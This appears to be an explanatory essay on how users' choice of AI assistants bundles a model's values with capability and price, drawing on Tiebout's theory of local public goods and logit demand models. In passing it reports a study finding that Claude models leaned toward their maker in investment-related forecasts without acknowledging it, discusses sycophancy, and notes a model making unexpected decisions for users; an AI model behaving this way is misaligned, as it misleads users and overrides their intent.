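# Bundling of values with capability and price in users' choice of AI models

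## What people get when they choose an AI model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to write answers to whatever a person types. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models as assistants, some free and some paid. A company that offers a model to users is its *provider*. As with a phone or a bank, users who choose an assistant get all its features together, including how it answers questions that divide people, so their choice may not mean they approve of every feature.

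Suppose a bookkeeper in Ohio wants help with spreadsheets, client letters and the occasional private question, and will pay for either ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro. Each costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* and Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?*, though only Anthropic also sells a discounted annual plan. ChatGPT Plus gives her GPT-6 Sol for ordinary chat, along with voice conversations, image generation and faster replies than on OpenAI's free plan. Claude Pro gives her a choice of Claude models. Anthropic's plan list also includes versions of Claude that work inside Excel and the Chrome browser, which would interest a bookkeeper.

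People also get connections to other apps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 describe links to iCloud mail and calendars and, for US users, to bank accounts. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe a similar finance feature and a connector that can draft and send mail in Microsoft 365. Speed also varies widely. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper from Italy's central bank, compared models on sale in summer 2026. It listed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 177 tokens (word fragments) a second, Claude Fable 5 at 73, and Kimi K3, also Chinese, at 33.

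After a few months, a user will also have a saved history that includes details about her clients and how she likes her letters written. Anthropic invites new users to copy their preferences from another provider, but Taboga lists accumulated conversations, and the personalization built on them, among the things that are hard to transfer. A user's *switching cost* is what she loses by changing providers.

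A user who chooses an AI model also chooses how it behaves. If a client wants a letter to the tax office that leaves out an awkward fact, the assistant might write it, write it with a warning, or refuse. The user cannot take an Excel feature from one company and the refusals from another. A *bundle* is a set of attributes that buyers can only take together. Taboga describes AI users as buying a model plus the software that steers it, the tools it can call, search, computing capacity and contractual guarantees, which fits this definition well.

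Advice on choosing an AI model tends to start with the user's tasks. Caswell's buyer's guide, *Claude vs. ChatGPT* (2026), lists writing, coding, AI tools, features and pricing as the five differences that might decide the choice. Modern Robotics' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Claude (December 2026)* (2026) advises anyone who will pay for only one assistant to match it to what they do most. A person can follow this sensible advice fully without forming any view about how the assistant behaves.

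### What a model's values are

A model's *values* are its settled tendencies on contested matters: what it refuses, which side it favors, how far it defers to the user, and what it puts first when aims conflict. Its *capability* is how well it does tasks whose results people can judge as right or wrong, better or worse. Using the word "values" this way does not imply that the model has convictions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) uses it for preferences that follow some general principle. The paper infers these preferences from what a model states or does, and does not assume that a preference seen in one setting will hold in all others.

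A model's values are easiest to see in what it refuses to do. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* noted that ChatGPT would not help a user forge a doctor's signature but would help one start a tobacco company without lecturing them. Another company could set different rules for both requests.

A model's position on abortion is harder to pin down, because the same model may answer differently when someone asks twice. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, dealt with this by averaging. They took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, abortion and immigration among them, and had a model answer every question five times. A second model, GPT-4o, then estimated for each answer the probability that it supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The first model's value on a topic T is the average of those estimates over all the questions and answers:

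v(T) = average of [ p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose) ]

A hypothetical model that scores (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) on abortion mostly avoids taking a side, while one that scores (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) mostly takes one. Not taking a side is also a position, and people on either side of the debate may dislike it.

A model's deference becomes visible when a user has a bad plan. Suppose someone wants to put her retirement savings into a friend's restaurant and asks for a letter to the bank. The assistant can write the letter, write it and add a warning, argue against the plan first, or tell her the plan is brilliant. The last response is *sycophancy*, which means flattery or agreement at the expense of accuracy. A model can also defer too little. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, acknowledged that its model sometimes makes unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is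 ambiguous.

Questions about sensitive history are unusual because they may well have a right answer. When a user asks what the Chinese army did in Beijing in June 1989, one model may describe the events and the disputed death tolls while another changes the subject. If the second model could have given the facts, the difference is one of values, not capability. Taboga lists censorship, with Chinese models as his example, among the differences in behavior that make models with similar test scores imperfect substitutes.

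### Where the values come from

Developers train a model in two stages, which *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) summarizes. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of books, websites and other writing. Most of its general knowledge comes from this stage, and perhaps some of its slant. *Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. The developer first trains the model to imitate example answers that people have written or rated (supervised fine-tuning), then has people rank competing answers and rewards the model for producing the kind they prefer. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check of correctness can replace the human judge. The choice of training conversations and the company's instructions to raters affect how the model balances helpfulness against caution.

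Companies also write principles down. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which a user can. For example, a hard rule bars the models from helping with a bomb, while a user who asks to be roasted overrides a default against abuse. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document and tests whether they do, but concedes that they do not yet fully match it.

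Finally, the model receives standing instructions, called the *system prompt*, before the user's first message. A provider can use it to adjust behavior without retraining the model, and users can often add instructions of their own. In Caoui's view, users' instructions can change a model's persona or the length of its answers but have less influence on its deeper traits, which firms have largely fixed by the time users write them.

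*Are We Aligned?* (2025) compared how 23 AI models, a US-representative sample, and people who build AI prioritized values such as performance. The priorities of OpenAI's o1 models tended to be closer to the builders' than to the public's. Those models are old now, and the resemblance does not prove that the builders caused it.

Each of these stages shapes a model's values as well as its capability. Bhatia and colleagues showed this by training small open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two popular collections of example conversations, which developers use to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. When a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability that its answers on immigration were neutral rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the training. When the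 same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, the probability of neutral answers rose by only 0.01, while that of supportive answers rose by 0.15. The researchers suggest that the model trained on WildChat probably picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's replies in those conversations and tended to stay neutral.

Later training on human preferences usually changed the model's stances less. In the standard data, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the model had little to learn from the contrast. The size of the shifts still varied. On abortion, none exceeded 0.13, but on climate change, one training method raised support by 0.27. When the researchers built data in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training could reshape the model's stances.

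In the same experiment, one base model ended up with two different stances on immigration, and the models' scores on standard ability tests did not fall. So a developer can apparently vary values while holding capability roughly steady, at least in models this small. Buyers cannot do this, because the provider decides on the data, the raters and the principles, trains a model or a small family of models, and sells the result. Someone who wants GPT-6 Sol's skills with Claude's manner on abortion cannot buy that combination. Settings for warmth or emoji let buyers adjust the bundle slightly, but Caoui treats even these as a choice among a few versions the firm has configured in advance.

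### What everyone wants, and what divides people

Economists call an attribute *vertical* if every buyer would want more of it at the same price, as with a phone's battery life. An attribute is *horizontal* if buyers disagree about which version is better, as they do about a phone's color. Caoui applies this distinction to language models, treating core abilities as vertical and tone, personality and writing style as horizontal. Using blind votes between pairs of answers, he found that people tend to favor models with high test scores, and that their tastes differ mainly over readability, length, tone and formatting.

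Users do not always prefer a more capable model. Caoui estimates that a high score on coding tests makes a model's answers more attractive for mathematics and programming but less attractive for writing and casual conversation.

Values are partly vertical, meaning that users largely agree on which are better, and partly horizontal, meaning that preferences differ. Almost every user wants an assistant that does not deceive her, and few would object when it refuses to help a stranger build a bomb, but no single approach to abortion suits everyone. Nearly everyone wants some caution, but people differ on how much. A nurse who asks about lethal doses wants much less than the parent of a depressed teenager. Sycophancy is hard to classify because most people would probably say they want an honest assistant, but a fair number of them will enjoy the praise.

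The horizontal part matters because progress in capability does not settle it. OpenAI says of its own models that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics and values. *PriceBench* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested 28 models from eight providers as booking agents, which had to choose among listings that differed in price, quality and brand. Five models nearly always took the first listing. Among the others, the weight a model gave to a low price over high quality was unrelated to its capability. It differed between models from the same company, and it shifted the average price of a booking by $146. A preference for thrift is a value in the sense of what a model puts first when aims conflict, and our bookkeeper could not have inferred it from a model's test scores or brand name. The tests did not cover agents that use tools over several steps,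 so her own assistant might behave differently when it books a real trip.

### The model and its maker

Users who choose a model also get its provider's conduct, which is distinct from the model's values. Conduct includes where the company places advertisements, what it does with conversations, whom it sells to and which governments it answers to. In *Introducing ChatGPT Go*, OpenAI announced that it would test ads for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans and keep Plus ad-free. OpenAI may also use conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out. Either policy could drive a customer away even if the model's answers stayed the same. Similarly, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks in June 2026. A subscriber who left because of the suspension, whatever its cause, was not reacting to how Fable 5 handled contested questions.

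Users respond to who makes a model. Banks, hospitals and law firms want a supplier they can hold liable, and Taboga notes that such worries are among the reasons people give for not moving to open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He adds that these worries matter more when a provider is subject to laws that compel cooperation with the state, such as China's National Intelligence Law. Suppose one customer avoids a Chinese assistant because of those laws and another because the model does not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. Both losses look the same in the provider's sales figures, though only the second customer objected to the model's values.

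A model's values can also affect how well it performs a task, as when it favors its maker. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to pop in the next five years, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and their answers rarely acknowledged the bias. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers warn against ranking models on these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. In the Claude models' case, values affected the answer to a practical question about money that had no political content.

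### From purchase to consent

Suppose the bookkeeper subscribes to Claude Pro because it works inside Excel. Anthropic receives the same $20 it would if she had compared the two assistants' answers on abortion and preferred Claude's, or if she disliked Claude's refusals but put up with them for the spreadsheets. Because people choose the whole package, their choices alone don't show what they think of the values in it.

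Saying that users accept a model's values can mean that they find the values tolerable given everything else they get. Continued use is decent evidence of that if users know roughly what the values are and could leave without losing much. It can also mean that they would pick these values if they could choose values separately, which continued use doesn't establish because they chose the values together with the model's capability and price. The distinction matters to anyone who argues that market success shows consent because users are free to leave and have stayed.

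A company that defends its model's defaults by pointing to its user numbers needs the more demanding claim to be true. A regulator who leaves model behavior to competition needs something close to it, since the regulator hopes that users who dislike a model's values will switch and that providers will understand why. Economists worked on a version of this problem long before chatbots, in Charles Tiebout's theory of families who choose a town and get its schools, police and taxes together.

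## Tiebout's theory of choosing by moving, and the bundle problem

In the early 1950s the economists Paul Samuelson and Richard Musgrave studied how a government could learn how much its citizens want of a *public good*, which Samuelson defined as a good that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. National defense is the usual example. People have to pay to get shoes, so a customer who buys a pair shows that it is worth at least the price to her. Defense protects people whether they pay or not. If the government taxed citizens according to what they said defense was worth to them, a shrewd citizen would name a low figure, pay a low tax and enjoy what the others had paid for. Samuelson and Musgrave concluded that no market could determine how much to spend on such goods.

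Charles Tiebout came across this problem as a graduate student in Musgrave's seminar at the University of Michigan. According to Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, Tiebout proposed an answer in class, but so jokingly that Musgrave couldn't tell how serious he was. A few years later, a colleague at Northwestern University complained about the cost of local services in Evanston, Illinois, and Tiebout asked why he didn't just move.

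Tiebout (1956) developed this idea in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*. Local governments provide many public services, such as schools, police, parks and roads. In 1954, American local governments spent about $17 billion on goods and services, compared with about $15 billion by the federal government outside defense. Services and taxes differ between towns, so a family leaving the city can pick a suburb with good schools and high taxes, or one with a municipal golf course. Because the family has to live in a town and pay its taxes to get its services, it reveals which services it wants by choosing where to move, much as shoppers reveal what they want by what they buy. Economists call this *Tiebout sorting*.

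In Tiebout's theory, each town offers its own pattern of taxes and services without trying to find out what people want, and the patterns that attract enough residents survive. Tiebout contrasted this with a national government, which has to take its citizens' preferences as given and adjust to them.

### What Tiebout assumed

Tiebout listed seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, have settled preferences, and go where they can best satisfy them.
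2. They know how communities differ in taxes and services, and they act on the differences.
3. They have a large number of communities to choose from.
4. Jobs don't tie them to a place. Tiebout imagined everyone living on dividends.
5. One community's services neither help nor harm the residents of another.
6. Each pattern of services has a best population size, at which the cost per resident is lowest, because something in the town is in fixed supply, such as land or beach.
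7. Communities below their best size try to attract residents, those above it try to lose some, and the rest try to stay as they are.

He also held each community's taxes and services fixed while people moved around.

Tiebout knew that the match between people and towns would still be imperfect. In his example, a town's residents want enough beach that 13,000 people need 500 yards. Once the town is full, anyone else who likes it has to take the next best place, and how much they lose depends on how similar that place is. To get a result as good as a private market's, he needed a second, deliberately extreme model with an infinite number of communities, in which a person could find an exact match even if it meant living alone. He conceded that this might amount to making each person his own municipal government.

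Moving also takes money and effort. In Tiebout's example, lifeguards organize and win higher wages, so taxes rise in every town with a beach. A resident who doesn't care about beaches will leave only if the tax savings outweigh the trouble of moving, so she may stay even if she doesn't want the lifeguards.

### The bundle problem

A town offers its services as a package. If it decides yes or no on each of k services, there are 2^k possible packages, so three services give 8 and ten give 1,024. A household with a firm view on all ten gets exactly what it wants only if some town within reach offers that one combination.

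Rhode and Strumpf (2001), in *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting*, state that people can sort completely only if there are at least as many communities as types of people. Greater Boston, which economists often treat as the model case, has 92 municipalities in the paper's data. That is enough to cover every combination of six yes-or-no services (64) but not of seven (128). People's tastes cluster, so the real number of types is probably well below the theoretical maximum, though a family's views on schools don't tell us much about its views on policing.

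A household that can't find its ideal package chooses the one that offers the most of what it values. Suppose a family would pay $5,000 a year for strong schools, $600 to live without a teenage curfew and $300 for a public library. Town A has strong schools and a curfew, but no library. Town B has weak schools, no curfew and a library. The family gets $5,000 worth of what it wants in A and $900 worth in B, so it moves to A. It would still move there if avoiding the curfew were worth $4,000 to it. The move shows only that the things the family likes about A matter more to it than the things it dislikes, though the mayor of A may well see new residents arriving and conclude that the curfew is popular.

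The economist Arnold Kling made this objection in a blog post by comparing government to cable television, where customers pay for the whole package to get the channels they want. He thinks local government has less reason to bundle its services. A cable company has to lay the cable anyway, and adding a channel then costs little, so a single price makes some sense. Schools and snow removal share no such cost. Kling treats the difficulty of leaving as a separate problem. He would gladly swap Maryland's government for that of Texas, but his friends are in Maryland. The problems are separate because the family in the example would still have to live with the curfew even if moving were easy.

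In the lecture slides *Tiebout Was Wrong… but Why?*, Caplan argues that because public schools are the main item in local budgets, perfect competition should produce plenty of towns full of childless people paying very low taxes, yet this package is uncommon. He gives two reasons why competition falls short. Most people have strong ties to a region, which leaves them with far fewer towns to choose from. Town leaders also earn about the same however well they do, so Caplan compares them to students taking a quiz that doesn't count toward the grade.

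The economist Truman Bewley published a more general critique in 1981. *When the Market Eats Itself*, from the public-finance newsletter polimetrics, cites it for the point that sorting leads to efficient results only under restrictive conditions that rarely hold. Rhode and Strumpf cite Bewley on one such condition, that services do not keep getting cheaper per person as a community grows. Otherwise, people with very different tastes may end up together in a few very large communities. Tiebout guarded against this by assuming that each town has a best size.

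### Do people sort?

Rhode and Strumpf tested the theory on about 140 years of American history. In their version of the model, a person moves only if the new community is better for her by more than the cost of moving:

U(new) > U(old) + m

Here U is how well a community's services suit her and m is the cost of moving. As m falls, more people can afford to join others like themselves, so communities should become more different, or at least no more alike. Moving costs did fall. Adjusted for inflation, traveling a mile by train cost 37.4 cents in 1895 and 13.4 cents in 1995.

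The communities became more alike. Across a national sample of municipalities, the spread in school taxes per person, relative to the average, fell by two-thirds between 1880 and 1992. Rhode and Strumpf also measured how separately different groups lived, using an index that runs from 0, when every community has the same mix, to 1, when the groups live entirely apart. For black Americans the index fell from 0.72 in 1870 to 0.57 in 1990. For presidential votes, across all counties outside Alaska, it fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. In Greater Boston, only racial separation clearly increased, which Rhode and Strumpf attribute mainly to discrimination.

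They conclude that other motives have mattered more than public services in where people live, not that services are irrelevant. In a large national housing survey, 5 percent of households that had moved in the past year gave public services, including schools, as their main reason. About half named either work or family and friends. Fischel reasonably responds to this kind of figure that someone who is moving anyway can ask about the schools with little extra effort. A new job may explain why a family left Chicago without explaining why it chose one Boston suburb over another. But the survey answers looked similar for moves within a single metropolitan area, and the long-run trends don't depend on survey answers.

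*Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification* (Bayer and McMillan, 2011) suggests that lower commuting costs can still encourage sorting. It estimates what households look for in a neighborhood and then simulates a fall in commuting costs. In the simulation, segregation by race and education rose markedly, and segregation by income rose somewhat less. This is compatible with the historical record if other factors reduced sorting by more. But the simulated households found it easier to live among people like themselves, which is not quite the same as choosing a town for its services.

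Research on air pollution gives more direct evidence that people move in response to local conditions. In *Do People Vote with Their Feet*, Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) compared how the populations of 25,166 half-mile-wide circles across urban California changed between 1990 and 2000. At the start, about a tenth of the circles were near a plant that reported toxic emissions. To separate the effect of pollution from other local differences, they controlled for income, housing and race, and made some comparisons only within the same school district or zip code.

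Circles that began the decade near a polluter lost 10 to 16 percent of their population relative to the others. Those that gained a polluter lost 5 to 9 percent, and those whose polluters left gained 5 to 7 percent. These estimates give every circle equal weight, however few people live in it. When the researchers gave more weight to circles with more people, the loss near existing polluters shrank to about 3 to 5 percent and the gain after polluters left shrank to about 3 percent. The effect of new polluters was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. So people do move in response to pollution, but much less than the unweighted estimates suggest.

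The two main studies also test different things. Banzhaf and Walsh studied moves toward cleaner air, which nearly everyone prefers. That makes it a vertical attribute, like a phone's battery life, so their model ranks communities from worse to better. Rhode and Strumpf looked at whether people with different tastes were increasingly settling in different places, and found little sign of it. Sorting by contested values would be sorting by taste, for which the evidence is weaker.

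Banzhaf and Walsh could attribute the moves to pollution only because they had thousands of similar places to compare. A mayor who only counts his residents cannot do this.

### Replies to the objection

*The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) sets out an argument that new towns may form to attract people whose tastes existing towns serve badly, as new firms do in a private market. The new towns' packages of services would ease the bundle problem most where land is available and many people are dissatisfied. A few hundred people who want an unusual mix of ten services will probably still not get it.

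Another answer is to break up the package. A household could belong to one body for schools, another for water and a third for policing, each with its own taxes and boundaries. If each of ten services came separately, in two versions, 20 offers would give households the same choices as 1,024 packages. American school districts with their own taxes are a partial example. But as long as a family's address determines its school district, the family still chooses everything at once when it chooses a house. The reform solves the bundle problem only if people can switch school authorities without moving.

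Banzhaf (2014), in *The Market for Local Public Goods*, sees bundling as a way to pay for public goods. Tourists who want to see elephants in southern Africa need a lodge and a guide. Because the lodge can turn away anyone who doesn't pay, a business can charge for the wildlife along with the room. Housing similarly lets a town collect money for its parks and police. Without the bundle, people could enjoy the public good for free, and Samuelson's problem would return. But this doesn't resolve Kling's complaint, because the town still can't tell from people's choice of a house which services they wanted.

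Defenders can also compare moving with voting, which also involves a bundle because a voter has to take a candidate's whole platform. One vote almost never changes the result, so, as Caplan notes, voters have little reason to inform themselves. A family choosing a town decides its own address, so it has a much better reason to research its choice. Not every mover has to be informed, either. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of over 500 households, argues that a minority of informed movers who shop around can put pressure on towns that benefits everyone. That is plausible for matters on which residents agree, such as wasteful spending, but if the informed movers want more policing and the rest want less, the pressure does not benefit the rest.

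### From towns to assistants

Moving is much easier for users of AI models than for households. The bookkeeper can open an account with another provider in minutes, though she may lose her saved history. She can also do the equivalent of living in two towns, by using Claude Pro for spreadsheets and a free ChatGPT account for private questions. Using several providers side by side is called *multi-homing*. Multi-homing undoes part of the bundle, because she can give each task to whichever assistant suits it. But the bundle remains within each task, since the assistant that writes her best letters to the tax office also comes with its own limits on what such a letter may leave out.

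A worker whose employer pays for only one assistant is still tied to it, much as someone who has to live near the factory is tied to a town. Tiebout also assumed that people's preferences were settled before they moved. Polimetrics, which applies his conditions to churches, points out that people raised in a religion learned from it what to want, so their satisfaction may not show that it suits them. Similarly, a user who finds other assistants cold after two years with a flattering one may have learned that preference from it.

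Users probably know less about their options than movers do. Tiebout noted that a town's costs are public record, so people can easily compare them with a neighboring town's. A user mostly sees how an assistant answers her own questions, so if she never asks about abortion, she may not learn how it handles the topic.

There are also few packages to choose from. *PriceBench*, the test of booking agents, covered eight providers, and eight packages can cover every combination of only three yes-or-no values. Even the 28 models in the test could cover every combination of four values (16) but not five (32). Users who dislike all the options can't easily start their own provider, because training a leading model is so expensive. They could retrain an open model, as Bhatia and colleagues did with small ones, but they would probably have to give up some capability.

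No fixed resource like the 500-yard beach limits an AI provider's size. It can serve more people by adding computing capacity, and each new subscriber helps pay for the training. Under these conditions, very large communities of people with different tastes form, such as the users of an assistant that serves both sides of the abortion debate. AI companies are closer to Kling's cable company than to a town, because they pay a large cost up front and the same training produces both the capability and the values. This only partly justifies bundling, since Bhatia and colleagues changed a small model's stance on immigration without lowering its test scores. A provider could apparently sell several versions, although it would have to test and maintain each one.

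Caplan's complaint about leaders with no stake in their performance applies less to AI companies, because they earn more when they have more subscribers. They therefore have a reason to respond to unhappy users, if they can tell what made them unhappy. They may still have little reason to consider people who never chose the assistant but are affected by its answers. Tiebout set aside this kind of case by assuming that towns don't affect one another.

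Tiebout's towns also keep the same policies while people choose among them. An AI provider can change what its model refuses overnight, so a user can end up with different policies without switching models. If she stays, she may have accepted the change or not noticed it. Providers also collect users' ratings and adjust their models to them, which makes them more like Tiebout's national government than his towns.

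### A mostly private service

The analogy fails on the point that Tiebout cared about most. Banzhaf describes public goods as goods that people can't be kept from enjoying if they don't pay, and that one person can enjoy without reducing another's enjoyment. An assistant's answers mostly lack both features. OpenAI can close an account when the payments stop, and the computing time used for one user's answer isn't available for someone else's. So Samuelson and Musgrave's problem hardly arises. The bookkeeper can't use Claude Pro while leaving her neighbors to pay for it, and Anthropic doesn't need to observe where she lives to learn that she will pay $20 for it. The bundle problem still applies because it doesn't depend on public goods. Banzhaf's example of a bundle is a car, which comes with an engine, a body and a stereo.

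A model's default behavior is somewhat closer to a public good. Everyone who uses the model gets the same policy on abortion, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Tiebout quotes Samuelson's remark that "one man's circus may be another man's poison," which fits such defaults well. But a provider can give two users different settings more easily than a town can run two police policies on one street, so whether users share the same policy is partly the provider's decision.

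Unlike the taxpayer in Samuelson's problem, the bookkeeper has no reason to hide what she wants. She might gladly tell Anthropic which refusals annoy her, but she can't do so by paying $20 a month.

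## What a choice between models can and cannot reveal

Economists have a standard method for inferring what people want from what they choose. Daniel McFadden developed it in the 1970s, applied it to urban travel, and shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for it. A commuter who takes the bus gets its fare, route and crowds together, so McFadden faced a problem much like that of an AI provider trying to infer what users want from their subscriptions.

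In this approach every option has a *utility*, a number for how much a person wants it, and she picks the option with the highest. For an AI model, the utility could be

utility = a × capability − b × price + c × match + r

Capability is a test score and price is in dollars a month. Match is 1 if this is the model whose values the user prefers and 0 if it isn't. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* are amounts of utility. The user gains *a* from each point of capability, loses *b* with each dollar, and gains *c* from a match. The last term, *r*, covers everything else, such as a pleasant voice or a sister who uses the same app. McFadden treated *r* as random because the researcher can't see it. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) explains that he did not think people choose at random.

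The researcher can therefore predict only probabilities. If the r terms are independent of one another and follow a certain bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probabilities take a simple form, the *logit formula*. For two models A and B,

probability of choosing B = exp(V_B) / [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)]

Here V is a model's utility without r, and exp(V) is about 2.718 raised to the power V. Each model's chance of being chosen depends only on the gap between the two V's. With no gap, each has a 50% chance, and with a gap of one point, the model with the higher V has a 73% chance.

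### Two markets with the same sales

Suppose that model A scores 8 for capability, model B scores 7, and both cost $20 a month. To each user, a capability point is worth 1 unit, a dollar is worth 0.05, and getting the model whose values they prefer is worth 0.5. Sixty percent of users prefer B's values and the rest prefer A's.

For a user who prefers B's values, V_A is 8 − 1 = 7 and V_B is 7 − 1 + 0.5 = 6.5, so she chooses B with probability 37.8%. For a user who prefers A's values, V_A is 7.5 and V_B is 6, so she chooses B with probability 18.2%. B's market share is 0.6 × 37.8% + 0.4 × 18.2%, or about 30%, although 60% of users prefer its values.

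Most of A's own customers (53%) prefer B's values, so A's managers would be wrong to take their 70% share as a sign that people like how A behaves. If each company surveyed only its own customers, A would find that 53% prefer B's values and B would find that 76% do, but the true figure for both groups together is 60%. The economist James Heckman studied errors of this kind, which arise when people select themselves into a sample. For example, economists see wages only for people who chose to work.

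Now suppose that nobody cares about values, so c is 0, and that a capability point is worth 0.85 instead of 1. A leads by 0.85 for everyone, and the formula again gives B a share of 30%. Someone who sees only the shares can't tell this market from the one where users care about values. Economists would say that the shares do not *identify* the weight on values, meaning that more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal that weight, since B would still have 30% with ten times as many users.

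The weights are easier to interpret in dollars. *Willingness to pay* is the price change that would offset a change in an attribute, and the lecture slides *Discrete Choice Modeling* describe it as generally a ratio of coefficients. Where users care about values, a match is worth 0.5 / 0.05 = $10 a month and a capability point is worth $20. A user who prefers B's values would be equally likely to choose either model if B cost $10 less. For a user who prefers A's values, B would have to cost $30 less, which means paying her $10 a month to use it. At equal prices, a user who values a match at half the subscription price is therefore still more likely to choose a model that is one capability point better.

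The ratio also avoids a technical difficulty. The general logit formula multiplies each V by a scale parameter, which is larger when r varies less from person to person. According to Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter*, choices identify only the products of this parameter and the weights. A weight of 0.5 therefore has no meaning by itself, but the scale cancels out in a ratio. If all three weights double, a match is still worth $10, but B's share falls to 18% because the reasons in r now matter less. If r disappeared altogether, everyone would choose A, the better package for both groups, even if most users preferred B's values.

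### Telling the markets apart

Ordinary price changes would hardly help tell the two markets apart. If A became $10 cheaper, B's share would fall to about 21% in both. The table includes this case and some more useful comparisons.

| B's share | Users care about values | Users ignore values |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 29.9% | 29.9% |
| If A cuts its price by $10 | 20.9% | 20.6% |
| If B adopts A's values | 26.9% | 29.9% |
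| Today, among users who prefer B's values | 37.8% | 29.9% |
| Today, among users who prefer A's values | 18.2% | 29.9% |

If B's provider retrained the model to share A's values and changed nothing else, B would lose three points of market share if users care about values and none if they don't. With millions of users, a difference that size is easy to measure. But providers seldom change only the values. When OpenAI moved ChatGPT from GPT-4o to GPT-5, capability and manner changed together. Caoui reports that OpenAI later brought GPT-4o back because users liked its style, even though GPT-5 was more capable. Style isn't quite the same as values, and one couldn't tell from the complaints alone which of them users missed. An unchanged market share is also hard to interpret, because users might not have noticed the change or might not have thought it worth the trouble of switching.

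For most products, economists can compare many versions sold in many places. Berry and Haile (2009), in *Identification of Discrete Choice Demand From Market Level Data*, study what such comparisons can establish when researchers have market shares and the characteristics of the products and markets. A handful of providers sell much the same AI assistants everywhere, so researchers have far less to compare.

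A *choice experiment* gets around this by asking people to choose between invented products whose attributes vary at random. The method is common in marketing, medicine and political science (*From Prompts to Preferences*, 2026). Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, used it with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each made six choices between two invented plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people review the conversations, whether the company trains its model on them, and whether answers contain sponsored content. Zou divided the weight on each attribute by the weight on price to estimate its value in dollars. Keeping human reviewers out, for example, was worth $11.20 a month. These attributes describe the provider's conduct, not the model's values, but the same design could offer combinations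 that nobody can buy, such as A's capability with B's values.

An experiment on values would have to account for people who want opposite things. Suppose the two plans have the same capability and price, and consider only the users in the example who care about values. B attracts 62% of those who prefer its values and 38% of the others, or 52% overall. A researcher who looked only at the overall figure might conclude that values hardly matter, even though they shift every user's choice, so she would also need to ask people about their own views.

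The main weakness of asking about invented plans is that respondents don't have to live with their choices. They may say they would pay for an attribute that they would never notice in use, particularly when the survey has just drawn their attention to it. *PRISM-X* (2026) addresses the lack of real payment by asking participants to bid for weekly subscriptions to four AI assistants. The researchers pick one assistant at random, and anyone who has bid at least what it costs to provide gets it at cost. Because the bid can't affect the price, participants do best to bid what the assistant is worth to them. A participant who values an assistant at $7 but bids $3 misses out when the cost is $4, and if she bids $9 she may have to pay $8. But each bid is for a whole assistant, so the researchers could learn what participants would pay for its values only if the assistants differed in nothing else.

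*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had people experience sycophancy instead of reading about it. The researchers randomly gave some participants a more sycophantic chatbot than others, without telling them which they had. They then asked each participant whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future task, and gave some participants the one they chose. Participants disliked the extra sycophancy. The researchers caution that people may still like the amount that ordinary models already provide, since the experiment only tested adding more. Flattery is also easier to notice in one conversation than a model's policy on abortion, which may not come up.

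Researchers can also compare groups of users whose values they already know, without inventing products. In the table, B does twice as well among users who prefer its values as among the others, but only where users care about values. A second paper, Berry and Haile's *Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers* (2009), examines what economists can learn from such data, which link each person's characteristics to her choice. But groups differ in more than their values. If the people who prefer B's values also do more creative writing, and B writes well, B will be popular with them even if none of them cares about its values.

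*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses results from an experiment in which participants chose between AI models. The experimenters randomly varied whether people saw brand names or neutral labels, and whether they saw political or general-knowledge material first. Supporters of different parties chose differently, but the paper explains that their choices can't establish how much political fit matters to them. They might care a lot about a political difference between models that looks small to them, or a little about one that looks large. In the formula, a weight of 0.5 on a full match gives the same choices as a weight of 1 on half a match. These cases would lead to different results if a provider moved its model's politics by a set amount, because users who care a lot about small differences would react more strongly.

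### What the chooser knew

The formula must use the match as the user perceives it. If the bookkeeper has never asked either assistant about abortion and assumes that they answer alike, values add the same amount to both utilities and don't affect her choice, however much she cares. Her choice is then no evidence of what she wants on abortion. Her failure to check might be weak evidence that she doesn't care much, but checking takes effort, and she may not have known that the answers could differ.

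Philosophers have long made this objection to *revealed preference*, the practice of inferring preferences from choices. In 1938, Paul Samuelson set out to remove unobservable states of mind from economics. He and later economists showed that if a person's choices are consistent enough, an economist can rank all the options from those choices alone. The basic requirement is that someone who picks x when y is available never picks only y when x is available.

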